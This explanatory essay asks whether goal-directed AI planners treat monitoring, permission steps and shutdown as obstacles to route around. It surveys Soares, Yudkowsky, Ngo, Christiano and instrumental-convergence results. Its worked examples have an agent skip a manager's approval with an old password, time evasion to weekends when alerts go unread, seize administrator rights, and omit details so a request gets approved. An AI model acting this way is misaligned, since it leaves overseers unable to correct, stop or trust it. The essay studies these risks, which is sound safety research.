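# Whether a Goal-Directed Planner Treats Its Safeguards as Ordinary Obstacles

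## What is an outcome-directed planner, and what counts as a safeguard?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) keep their systems in check by limiting what the systems may do, monitoring them, and retaining a way to switch them off. AI safety researchers disagree about how a capable system with a goal would respond to these safeguards. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, argue that the reasoning that gets a system past a broken tool, a delay or an unhelpful person will also get it past monitoring, permissions and shutdown, unless its developers specifically exempt these safeguards. Some critics think such an exemption is easier to build than Soares and Yudkowsky suggest. Others doubt that current systems reason in the way Soares and Yudkowsky describe.

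The dispute has become practical with the spread of AI agents, which are language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that run software, use the web and work through long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their working environment, while a newer model for long tasks often kept trying. Whether this is what Soares and Yudkowsky had in mind depends on how one defines a planner, an obstacle and a safeguard.

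### The parts of a planner

An outcome-directed planner is a system that compares possible courses of action by their predicted results and takes the one that scores best. It needs a model that predicts results, a search that finds courses of action, and a score that ranks the results. *Consequentialist cognition*, Yudkowsky's entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, lists the same three requirements in its summary and calls this way of selecting actions "consequentialist". The term describes how a system picks its actions and is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name. For example, a traveller goes to the airport in order to be in Oxford later. A chess program that looks many moves ahead is also a planner, though only about chess.

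As Yudkowsky notes, an order of preference is not enough when predictions are uncertain. Suppose one plan leads to the best result half the time and the worst result otherwise, while another leads for certain to something in between. Knowing which result is best does not settle which plan to take; for that the planner needs numbers. The value of a plan is then the sum, over all the outcomes it might lead to, of each outcome's probability times its score:

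V(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

P(outcome | plan) is the probability that the system's model assigns to an outcome if the system follows the plan, and U(outcome) is the score of that outcome. The planner chooses the plan with the highest V.

Suppose an agent has to deliver a sales report by noon, and it scores 1 if the report is on time and 0 if it is late. Fetching the figures from the main server has a 0.9 chance of success, and rebuilding them from backups has a 0.7 chance, so the agent tries the server. If the server fails, the value of that plan drops to, say, 0.2, and the agent switches to the backups because that plan is now better. Planners are useful in large part because they can switch like this without anyone having written a rule about failing servers.

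Philosophers and computer scientists often describe agency more broadly. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) list seven capacities, including representing the environment, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, and planning over time. They treat each as a matter of degree, so that even a robot vacuum cleaner has a little agency. They also observe that human operators still set most of the goals of today's AI agents and leave the system only to choose sub-goals and carry out plans. A planner therefore needs no desires of its own. Even if its goal comes entirely from a user's request, the worry about safeguards remains, because it concerns the means, which people leave to the system.

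### Planners by construction and planners by behaviour

A system can act as if it were weighing results without doing so. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an "optimizer" only if it internally searches through possibilities for those that do well on an objective represented inside it. By that standard, a bottle cap that reliably keeps water in the bottle is not an optimizer, though the person who designed it was. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction using the game of Pong. A program that has learned to play may just repeat whatever won last time, with no model of what would happen if it moved the paddle.

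In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (November 2023), Soares uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviourist sense, making no claim about what goes on inside the system. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

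Which kind of planner a language-model agent might be is partly an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is correct only if the word after it is "accountant". The largest model did this reliably, while the smallest always produced "a". When the researchers switched off the internal features that represented the coming word, models did worse at producing "an". When they amplified those features in cases where models had failed, models did better. The models were therefore planning in a limited sense, one word ahead. When writing rhyming couplets, they often chose a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. *How Far Ahead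 Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) likewise reports "a myopic planning horizon" inside models while they reason step by step in writing.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It studies an agent moving through a grid towards a goal. The researchers decoded a rough map and plans of several steps from the agent's internal states, and its actions broadly matched them. Decoding is weaker evidence than switching features on and off because, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, a model can contain information it doesn't use. All of this evidence comes from small models or toy tasks, so it doesn't establish how the strongest agents of 2026 plan. Those agents can also plan in writing, by listing options and revising them, and a short internal planning horizon may matter little when they do.

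A language model is not a planner by construction, as a chess program is, because no programmer wrote a search and a score into it. It may do something like this search and scoring in its written reasoning, and over long tasks it increasingly behaves like a planner. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) cautions that several incompatible accounts of a model's inner workings can fit the same outputs, so "shutdown avoidance" describes what a model produced and does not establish what it intended. For these agents, "planner" is therefore safest as a description of behaviour.

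A true planner can assign a high value to a course of action that it has never tried and that nobody has ever rewarded, because its model predicts a good result. A system that repeats what worked in training will bypass a safeguard only if something similar enough worked before. Conclusions about true planners therefore can't be applied to language-model agents without further evidence.

### Obstacles and safeguards

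An obstacle is anything that lowers the predicted score of the plan a system would otherwise follow, such as the failed server. A safeguard is a measure people use to keep a system in check, and the ones at issue here are monitoring, permissions and shutdown. Because a safeguard is defined by its purpose rather than its effect on the score, it isn't always an obstacle. For example, a permission that a supervisor grants within a second is hardly an obstacle. The claim about planners concerns only safeguards that do lower the predicted score.

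Each of the three safeguards changes the sum differently. A permission blocks a particular action or delays it until someone approves. OpenAI describes the usual arrangement for AI assistants, in which the controls block disallowed actions outright and the assistant has to ask the user before taking sensitive ones. A permission lowers the value of plans that rely on the restricted action and leaves the value of all other plans unchanged.

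Monitoring is different, because observation alone changes no outcome. A log that nobody reads leaves every plan worth what it was worth before. Monitoring matters to a planner only through the intervention it may trigger. If q is the chance of an intervention, then

V(plan) = (1 − q) × V(plan, no intervention) + q × V(plan, intervention)

If the sales-report agent has a plan worth 0.9, and the chance q that a monitor will cause someone to stop the work for good is 0.3, the plan's value falls to 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. This chance is higher for plans that look more suspicious. An intervention can also be temporary. The monitor that OpenAI introduced in 2026 follows a model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who may then let the work continue.

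Shutdown stops a planner from taking any further action. Any plan with steps left loses the value those steps would have added, but whatever the planner has already achieved remains. A planner loses nothing from shutdown if it has finished its task and its score doesn't depend on anything that happens later.

Getting round a safeguard means acting so that it does not have its intended effect, whether by disabling, avoiding or deceiving it. Asking for permission and waiting for the answer does not count, and neither does openly telling a supervisor that a rule is bad. Deciding what effect was intended sometimes takes judgement. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to touch a company's live customer records. If the agent works on a test copy, the rule has had its intended effect. But if it reaches the live records by a route the rule's author forgot to mention, it has got round the rule, even though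 it has not violated the rule's wording.

An exemption is any feature of a system's goals, search or training that stops it from treating safeguards as it treats other obstacles. It might be a score penalty for tampering with the off switch, a search that never generates plans involving the switch, or a learned habit of stopping to ask. A stronger lock is not an exemption, because it makes a workaround harder to find but doesn't stop the system from looking for one. Under Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, designers should first consider how to build an AI that wants its off switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. The entry also lists what a full exemption for a shutdown button would require. The system would have to want the button to exist, want to be suspended once someone presses it, want the button to follow the operators' decisions, have no wish to influence those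 decisions, and want only an orderly suspension to follow. The alternative is a system that makes no plans involving the button at all.

### The claim and its history

The idea predates current language models. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), traces it to a 2014 proposal that researchers look for ways to make capable AI systems "corrigible", meaning that they accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible, without resisting or manipulating them. The Arbital entry on the non-adversarial principle already makes the central point that an agent that searches in general for ways to fetch coffee would, by default and if smart enough, also search for ways to prevent its own shutdown. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017), Yudkowsky concluded that for every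 proposed safety measure, designers should immediately ask how to keep it from setting the system against them.

In March 2023, Soares developed this idea further in *Deep Deceptiveness*. He imagined an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory and whose training prevents it from thinking about deceiving its operators. The operators take time to review long instructions. The AI cannot think about the review as such, but it notices the delay and tries to reduce it as it would any other. It gets around a safeguard without ever representing it as one. Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely in its details, but he argues that tackling newly found obstacles is so general a reaction that designers cannot train it away without crippling the system.

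His November 2023 essay makes the point most bluntly. He argues that a system good enough at long tasks is a general remover of obstacles, and that when its makers protest and try to shut it down, "that's just another obstacle, and you're just another wrench", where a wrench is anything the world throws into a plan. The 2025 supplement makes the same claim about restrictions in general. It says that solving real problems is about routing around obstacles, and that this "naturally means finding ways around the programmer's guardrails" whenever they stand in the way of an objective. Developers can try to add "special carve-outs", in which the AI suspends its problem-solving while people correct it, but the supplement calls this "a far more fragile and delicate endeavor" than giving the AI one unified set of dispositions.

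That passage contains three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The capability claim is that a system can use the same reasoning that handles obstacles to find ways around safeguards. The propensity claim is that a system with this reasoning will use it that way. The exemption claim is that only a special exemption prevents this, and that exemptions are fragile. Yudkowsky and Soares go from capability to propensity with little more than the words "naturally means", and a reader can accept the capability claim without accepting the propensity claim.

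*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines an AI model as capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried, and defines its propensities as its behavioural tendencies. A model may know how to teach someone to make a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so. An experiment that orders an agent to evade a monitor therefore measures capability. To measure propensity, an experiment must leave the agent a choice. The result still depends on the setting, including the agent's standing instructions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) places models on scales for traits such as risk aversion, and shifts a model along a scale by changing those instructions. A measured rate of getting round safeguards therefore describes a particular agent under the instructions used in the test.

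The exemption claim is the hardest to pin down. If an exemption is any feature that stops a system from treating safeguards as it treats other obstacles, then it is true by definition that only an exemption will stop it. The substance of the claim is that exemptions are "special" and "fragile", meaning that ordinary training does not tend to produce them along with everything else, and that they do not last as the system becomes more capable. Soares does not say that building an exemption is impossible, and in *Deep Deceptiveness* he sketches two ways developers might build one for deception. They could build a system that would not in fact further its goals by deceiving its operators, or one that never combines its patterns of thought in a way that lets it notice and exploit the usefulness of deceiving them. He thinks most developers are aiming for the second, and that it requires significantly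 more mastery of the system's mind than they seem to expect.

Critics have challenged Soares on this point too. A reviewer of his November 2023 essay found nothing new in it for people who already knew the standard arguments, and objected that it left out the well-known ways out. An AI might pursue a distant goal but also want to act with integrity, and the desire for integrity might be strong enough to win when the two conflict, as happens in people. Or the AI might pursue its goal through internal processes that never make turning on its overseers look attractive. Both are exemptions in the sense used here, and the reviewer evidently thinks they could hold, while admitting that they are full of difficulties. The remaining way out is to avoid building systems that pursue long-range goals on their own, for instance by keeping people in the loop. That would avoid the problem without refuting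 any of the three claims, but it would mean giving up some of what makes such systems worth building.

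## Why would a planner treat a safeguard like any other obstacle?

Soares and Yudkowsky say little about how a system gets from being able to go round a safeguard to actually doing so. For an outcome-directed planner the gap is easy to fill. Neither of them numbers the steps, but their argument needs five premises:

1. The planner's score depends only on outcomes.
2. The planner's model of the world includes the safeguard, or at least its effects.
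3. The safeguard lowers the predicted score of the best plan.
4. There is a way round the safeguard, and it costs less than it gains.
5. Nothing in the score marks the safeguard as different from other obstacles.

If all five premises are true, the planner bypasses the safeguard, because a planner by definition takes the plan with the highest predicted score, and complying scores lower than bypassing. The planner doesn't have to resent supervision or care about its own survival. The argument also doesn't depend on instrumental convergence (the thesis that a few means, such as staying in operation, serve most final goals), since it concerns one safeguard and one plan. The disagreement is over how often all five premises hold.

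### An approval step and a broken server

Suppose an agent can earn 100 points for completing a task, but one step needs a manager's approval. If the agent waits, the approval comes in time with probability 0.55. The agent has also found an old password that would let it skip the approval, though the extra work subtracts 2 points from its score. If it uses the password, there is a 0.10 probability that someone notices and halts it, in which case it gets nothing for the task. Otherwise, it succeeds with probability 0.95.

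V(wait) = 0.55 × 100 = 55

V(go round) = (1 − 0.10) × 0.95 × 100 − 2 = 83.5

The agent uses the password. Now suppose the obstacle is a broken server instead of an approval step. Waiting for the repair works with probability 0.55. A backup machine would do the job with probability 0.95 unless a technician takes it offline, which has a probability of 0.10, and setting it up reduces the payoff by 2. The numbers are the same, so the agent makes the same choice and uses the backup. We would call it resourceful for using the backup but insubordinate for using the password, because a person added the approval step in order to be able to say no, and the agent's calculation doesn't include that purpose.

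The manager might not approve the request because they are at lunch, or because they have read it and think it is a mistake. The planner counts both only as part of the 0.45 chance of failure.

### When a premise fails

If the score also counts how the planner gets its results, the agent may wait even though using the password would deliver more. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, suggested aims of this kind in a discussion of Rohin Shah's draft summary of that debate. Ngo said a system might aim chiefly at plans with certain properties, such as deference to a user, and not only at what the plans achieve. According to Shah, Yudkowsky answered that such systems are possible, but that these aims tend to weaken the planning, so the first very capable systems probably won't have them.

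A planner can't deliberately get around something its model leaves out. In a comment on the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky mocked researchers who rely on this. They train a system that learns only from situations it has already been in, never update it on shutdowns, and then announce that it hasn't learned to avoid them. Such a result isn't evidence about a system that can imagine situations it has never met. Nor does a planner's model need to contain much for the planner to work around a safeguard. In Soares's story of the biology laboratory, the AI had no concept of a review by its operators and still worked to shorten the delay the review caused.

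The safeguard may also interfere so little that the planner gains nothing by bypassing it. If the probability of timely approval were above 0.835, waiting would give the agent a better chance of success than using the password. Developers can make timely approval that likely by hiring more managers or requiring approval less often, and a manager who catches mistakes might even raise the agent's chance of success. But when the manager refuses, the value of waiting falls to 0, so the agent has the most to gain from the password in the cases the approval step is meant for.

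There may also be no workaround worth taking. If using the password carried a penalty of more than 30.5, the agent would wait. Changing the password would remove that route, but the agent would keep looking for others.

Finally, the score may treat the safeguard differently from other obstacles, for instance by penalizing the agent for skipping approval. This would exempt the safeguard from being treated as an ordinary obstacle, whereas quick approvals and changed passwords do not change how the agent chooses.

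### Deterrence

If the developers improve their monitoring so that someone notices and halts the agent with probability q, the password route is worth 95 × (1 − q) − 2, while waiting is still worth 55.

| Chance of a halt (q) | Value of going round | Value of waiting | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 83.5 | 55 | Goes round |
| 0.30 | 64.5 | 55 | Goes round |
| 0.40 | 55 | 55 | Has no reason to prefer either |
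| 0.50 | 45.5 | 55 | Waits |

When q is 0.50, the agent still treats the approval step as an obstacle, and it waits only because the detour has a lower expected value than waiting. Anyone who watched the agent only at that value of q would see it comply every time.

The planner's best option can change even if the monitor stays the same. If managers become busier and the chance of timely approval drops from 0.55 to 0.30, the detour is the better option until q reaches about 0.66, and a monitor that used to be good enough no longer is. The planner also acts on the q it predicts, which may differ from the true one. If it works out that nobody reads the alerts at weekends, it will predict a q close to 0 on Saturday. More capable agents may also find routes that are harder to detect, which lowers q further.

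An agent whose exemption held would wait whether q, the probability of a halt, was 0.50, 0.10 or 0. An experimenter can tell the two kinds of agent apart by lowering q, making sure the agent believes the change, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Deterrence can still be useful. Banks audit honest clerks too, and when nobody can check an agent's motives, raising q may be the best that developers can do, though they have to keep it high for as long as the agent runs.

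### Soares's argument from long tasks

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues that developers who want long tasks done will build a system to which this arithmetic applies, whether they mean to or not. Long projects run into surprises that nobody could have planned for. To finish one, a system has to understand what went wrong each time, deal with it and return to its original target instead of wandering off towards something new. When developers select systems for finishing long projects, they are also selecting for this habit.

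He also claims, with what he calls "even less argument," that the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on. Early humans behaved as if they were trying to pass on their genes, but they wanted good meals and the admiration of friends, which became clear when their descendants invented birth control.

In his notes on the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares compares a plan that reliably reaches a distant goal to a laser that has to hit a small, faraway target. The plan needs ways to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it when it meets a mirror. Shutting the system down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like putting a mirror in its path. We want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except these. Yudkowsky liked the analogy because it conveyed why accepting correction conflicts with how a powerful planner works, rather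 than being merely unrelated to it.

The analogy assumes that whatever corrects for disturbances can't easily tell one kind from another, but people often can. A courier company that has lasted decades is very good at routing its vans around floods and roadworks, yet its drivers still stop at police roadblocks. Deterrence explains some of this, but most drivers would stop without it. Soares could answer that drivers already care about many other things when they take the job, while a machine has only the concerns its training gave it. He allows that designers with enough understanding could build a mind whose plans fail in one chosen respect, but he doesn't think this would happen by default.

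### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky gave Ngo a different reason to think that skill with ordinary obstacles carries over to safeguards. He said it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but could not drive blue ones after a few alterations, because the two problems have so much in common. Any pattern that training finds for red cars will be close to the pattern for blue cars, so the developers get both even if they want only one.

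To get past a broken server, an agent has to find out what is blocking it, list other routes to the same result and check which passwords work. It needs the same skills to get past an approval step, so it is hard to see how anyone could teach it to do one without the other.

This supports only the capability claim. Yudkowsky allows that developers can perhaps ask for a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to. He rules out a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones merely because nobody trained it on them. Later in the debate he adds that a system might only ever drive red cars, and that the danger is how close its thinking is to what blue cars require if it ever "happens to get pointed towards" one.

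A lot depends on how hard it is to train the refusal. Ngo asked what makes it difficult to give a search process "blind spots, or deontological overrides", meaning rules that take priority over its goal. Yudkowsky first addressed superintelligence, which would not miss a strategy that we can see. He then said that hard problems break down into many subproblems, and that training tends to find one set of patterns that covers them all before it finds a separate solution for each. This is a good reason to think blind spots would be hard to train, but a much weaker reason to think the same of overrides, because an override leaves the general skill intact and only limits its use.

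In an exchange about overrides three days earlier, Ngo had suggested that training on plenty of data that rewards obedience might produce a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky replied that when you train hard for one thing, you also get other things that went along with it in training. He also argued that a rulebook good enough to replace planning would have to be impossibly long, because reality is complicated. Ngo agreed about the rulebook. But a rule like "wait for approval" only has to exclude some plans, not replace planning, and it can be short.

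After the second session, Soares wrote that some of Ngo's pushback "didn't feel quite frontally answered", and the question about overrides seems to me a fair example. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that a lasting refusal is impossible. When Shah's draft said that catastrophe would follow "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of AI plans, Yudkowsky asked for the wording "by default" instead.

### Is answering a question the same as wanting something?

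Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected to Soares's essay that a system can be very good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. If it does just as well when asked about Y, it was using general knowledge of what leads to what, and the goal came from the question. Christiano pointed out that language-model agents already adapt to obstacles when a prompt tells them to achieve something, and that people can change their goal by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about AI risk require "wanting" in another sense, where a system has a goal people can't control or test, and Christiano thought Soares was conflating the two.

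He did expect more powerful systems to want things, but less because of long tasks than because of training that gives a system high reward in many different settings. He thought such training would lead the system to want reward, or something that regularly goes with it.

In the approval example, a system that only answers questions would recommend using the password if asked for the plan with the best expected result. It isn't trying to get anyone to follow that advice. The manager can read the plan and reject it, or ask for the best plan that includes waiting. But if a program automatically carries out every answer, together they skip the approval, even though neither the system nor the program has a goal of its own.

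Yudkowsky had made a similar point when Ngo described a planner that writes plans for hypothetical situations. He granted that it might be somewhat safer, but said that it becomes the dangerous planner, without any other internal change, if its hypothetical situation is the real world. Soares pointed out that describing a plan is still different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed but said the hypothetical planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the thing people fear.

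Soares gave another reply in a comment on Raemon's 2022 dialogue, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Nobody can write out a complete plan for a long series of biology experiments, because it would need a branch for every possible result. Someone has to consult the planner again after each result, and by then the planner is in effect steering the project. A critic commenting on Soares's 2023 essay saw no problem with consulting the planner afresh each time. People could train a system for six-month projects by rating how promising each hour's actions look. Such a system might come to pursue the next rating rather than the project's success. It would then have little reason to get around a safeguard that threatens only the final result, although it might also do the project less well.

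I think Christiano is right that skill at planning doesn't imply a fixed goal, which removes one reason to expect a system to resist when people change the question it is given. But this doesn't help with a system that automatically executes the highest-scoring plan, as many AI agents nearly do.

### Can understanding outrun agency?

Ngo himself objected that a system may understand the world much better than people do and still have little agency, by which he roughly meant large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. People have both, he argued, because they evolved in bodies that had to survive among rivals, and because each generation had to learn about the world almost from scratch. A system that learns by answering scientific questions has no such history. Ngo imagined one that analyses experiments superbly for a few days but loses track of its work after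 a week or a month, because nobody trained it to remember for longer. It might also have very little idea that it is an AI or that people are training it.

If so, developers could get much useful work from systems that are hardly planners at all. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought it plausible that someone could build a superhuman theorem prover that was not agentic. Science seemed different to him, because designing an experiment already means searching for actions with particular consequences. He also doubted that a system would stay within the limits set by its training. As he recalled, one language model was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000.

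Commenting on Raemon's dialogue, which argued that most plans likely to cure cancer involve dangerous planning, Ngo asked where the danger starts. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to founding a billion-dollar company to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, yet chess programs have been beating grandmasters for years without hurting anyone. Another commenter suggested that the danger grows with a task's difficulty and with how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or twice that level.

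A planner may start treating safeguards as obstacles at quite a low level of capability. An agent can notice that an approval step is delaying a report without knowing that it is an AI or having long-term goals. The gap between understanding and agency also depends on what developers choose to train. Ngo and Yudkowsky were arguing about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that lost coherence quickly. Companies have since built agents for the kind of long task that Ngo hoped training might leave out. One of these is the OpenAI model that often kept trying where its predecessors had stopped.

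### Is a stated limit an obstacle at all?

Suppose the manager says, "Finish the report by noon, but send nothing without my approval." A natural objection is that the limit is part of the task, so a report sent without approval fails even if it is on time. If the score reflects the whole instruction, using the password is worth −2 whatever the chance of a halt, and waiting is worth 55, so the agent waits even when nobody is watching.

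This works if the limit has become part of what the system pursues. Stating the limit in the prompt doesn't guarantee that, and Soares's second claim was that a system's target may differ from the one people asked for. Experiments are needed to measure how closely current agents keep to stated limits. Many safeguards also never appear in the instructions. A user who asks for a report seldom mentions the company's monitoring software or the engineer who can shut the agent down.

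Even a limit that becomes part of the goal can fail, because the planner may then look for ways to make approval more likely. Suppose the agent could raise the chance of approval from 0.55 to 0.80 by leaving an awkward detail out of its request, and that doing so reduces the plan's value by 2. That plan is worth 78, and the report goes out on time with the manager's approval. The agent has followed the instruction but still got round the safeguard, since the manager no longer knows what she is approving. Yudkowsky told Ngo that a system that selects plans because people will press "approve" is still selecting them by their results. The manager could add that requests must be complete and honest, but she would then be relying on the agent to judge what counts as complete.

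## How does the claim relate to instrumental convergence?

Most discussions of why an AI system might resist shutdown start from instrumental convergence, a thesis that Steve Omohundro argued for in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom, as quoted in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), defines it as the claim that certain things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists Bostrom's candidates as preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, getting better technology, and acquiring resources. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi and one that wants to paint a logo on the moon will both get further if they keep running.

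Yudkowsky and Soares rely on both instrumental convergence and the claim that a planner treats its safeguards as ordinary obstacles (the obstacle claim). Their 2025 supplement notes that keeping one's goal and gaining control of one's environment are convergent, then adds routing around obstacles as a further reason for pessimism. Both arguments imply resistance to shutdown, so they are easy to confuse, but they start from different assumptions.

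### One goal and one safeguard

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, whereas the obstacle claim requires only one goal and one safeguard in its way. The obstacle claim also has a narrower conclusion. In the approval example, the agent uses an old password, sends its report and stops, without acquiring money, copies of itself or lasting control of anything.

Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind would be irrational for this agent, because doing so would delay the milk. But suppose the shop requires robots to wait at the door for a member of staff. This rule is an obstacle because it also delays the milk, and the agent will slip past if that is quick and easy. Gallow also mentions an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence. It has no use for self-preservation, but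 if its operators had to approve every termination, it would look for a way around the approval.

Shutdown after a task is finished is not an obstacle, though the agent may not be certain it has finished. If the sales-report agent is 99% sure that its report arrived, staying on to check could raise its expected score by up to 0.01, and it would resist shutdown only if resisting lowered that score by less than checking raised it. Monitoring that never leads to an intervention is not an obstacle either. It removes none of the agent's options, so instrumental convergence gives no reason to evade it.

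The two claims have more similar implications on long tasks. Suppose an agent loses 2 points each time it gets round an approval step, but can lose 10 points once to obtain administrator rights and permanently remove every approval step. If four steps remain, getting round them individually loses only 8 points, but with six it loses 12, so obtaining the rights is better. The agent then has lasting power over the system, even though it has only one goal and has only removed obstacles.

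Instrumental convergence can also help fill a gap in the argument about obstacles when nobody knows the agent's goal. The argument assumes that the safeguard lowers the predicted score of the best plan, but nobody can calculate that score without knowing the goal. If shutdown would get in the way of most goals, though, it would probably get in the way of this one.

### How many goals does shutdown obstruct?

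Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* using Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward possible. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent might have.

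Take an agent with two possible actions. One shuts it down permanently. The other takes it to a junction, from which it can go on to any of three end states and stay there. Only the end state counts towards its reward. Suppose we draw the rewards for the four end states (shutdown included) independently from one continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each state then has a one in four chance of having the highest reward, and avoiding shutdown is best in three cases out of four. With k alternatives to shutdown,

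P(avoiding shutdown is best) = k / (k + 1)

which is a half for one alternative and 99% for 99.

The general result doesn't require independent draws. If any four different rewards, say 0, 1, 2 and 3, are assigned to the four states in all 24 possible orders, shutdown gets the highest reward in six orders and another state gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that when an agent cares about its average reward over the long run, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour ending up outside a given state as favour staying in it. An agent can't leave a shutdown state, so it must never enter one if it wants to end up elsewhere. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions over the game's states make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, although few of them resemble the usual score.

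In the same small model, the share of goals that a safeguard obstructs depends on the safeguard. Forced shutdown obstructs three in four goals, while a permission restriction that closes one of the three other end states obstructs only the one in four that rank that state highest.

Turner and colleagues define power as the average reward an agent could obtain from a position across many possible reward functions, excluding the reward for its present state. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4, the expected maximum of three draws. This definition does not make seeking power automatically optimal, because gaining power can be a detour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, gives an example in which one action leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3,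 yet the first is optimal for only a third of random rewards and the second for two thirds.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The agent follows an optimal policy, which Turner and colleagues concede is rare even for superhuman systems on complex tasks, though they expect their main conclusions to generalize. Rewards attach to states, and the result counts possible reward functions without asking which ones developers would choose. Avoiding shutdown is also free in the small case. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and avoiding shutdown costs c, the share of goals that favour avoiding it is

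3/4 − c + c⁴/4

A cost of 0.25 lowers the share to about 50%, and a cost of 0.5 lowers it to about 27%. The formula applies to random goals, but a developer who knows the agent's goal can compare the cost with what the agent would lose under that goal.

The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had nine end states in the small case, agents with random goals would go there nine times in twelve. Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would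 see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, they can no longer infer much from shutdown being a single state.

Thorstad has some sympathy for the latter reply, which is more plausible. But it also applies to the other end states. If the three states beyond the junction differ only in the colour of a lamp, they shouldn't count as three separate states. The figure of three in four therefore illustrates the argument and is not a forecast for any real system. When the goal is known, the obstacle claim doesn't depend on such a count.

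### Does a random goal favour survival?

Gallow and Tarsney both ask what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its goals, and they disagree about survival. Gallow draws an agent's desires at random from all the desires it could have, without favouring any outcome in advance. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is shutdown. This agrees with the small case, where shutdown had a one-half chance of being preferred to a single alternative.

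Biases appear once there are more actions or later choices. Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or lead to more choices later on. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources. An action that leads to more choices can also risk death. In his example, an agent can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires will probably play the first round.

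The bias against chance could lead an agent either to comply with a safeguard or to avoid it. The agent has a reason to comply with a monitor if it doesn't know whether anyone will stop it from getting round the monitor, but it has a reason to avoid waiting for an approval if it doesn't know what the manager will decide.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. Once destroyed, an agent can bring about only the distribution that follows if it does nothing. If it survives, it can usually produce that same distribution by doing nothing, and it can produce many others too. In this idealized picture, survival is never worse than destruction and is better for at least some goals. If the distribution after destruction lies strictly inside the range of what the agent could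 otherwise achieve, survival is better for almost any goal, and the agent will accept some sacrifice or risk to survive.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree about whether sitting still and being shut down count as the same outcome. Tarsney's argument holds only if the two have the same results, whereas Gallow allows that an agent may care which action it took, so that they are different possibilities and it may value them differently. Tarsney's picture better fits a planner that cares only whether a report arrives, and Gallow's better fits an agent that cares whether it obeyed an order to shut down. An exemption might give an agent this kind of concern.

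Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank all of an agent's options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

| Agent's goal | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of favouring one outcome |
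|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

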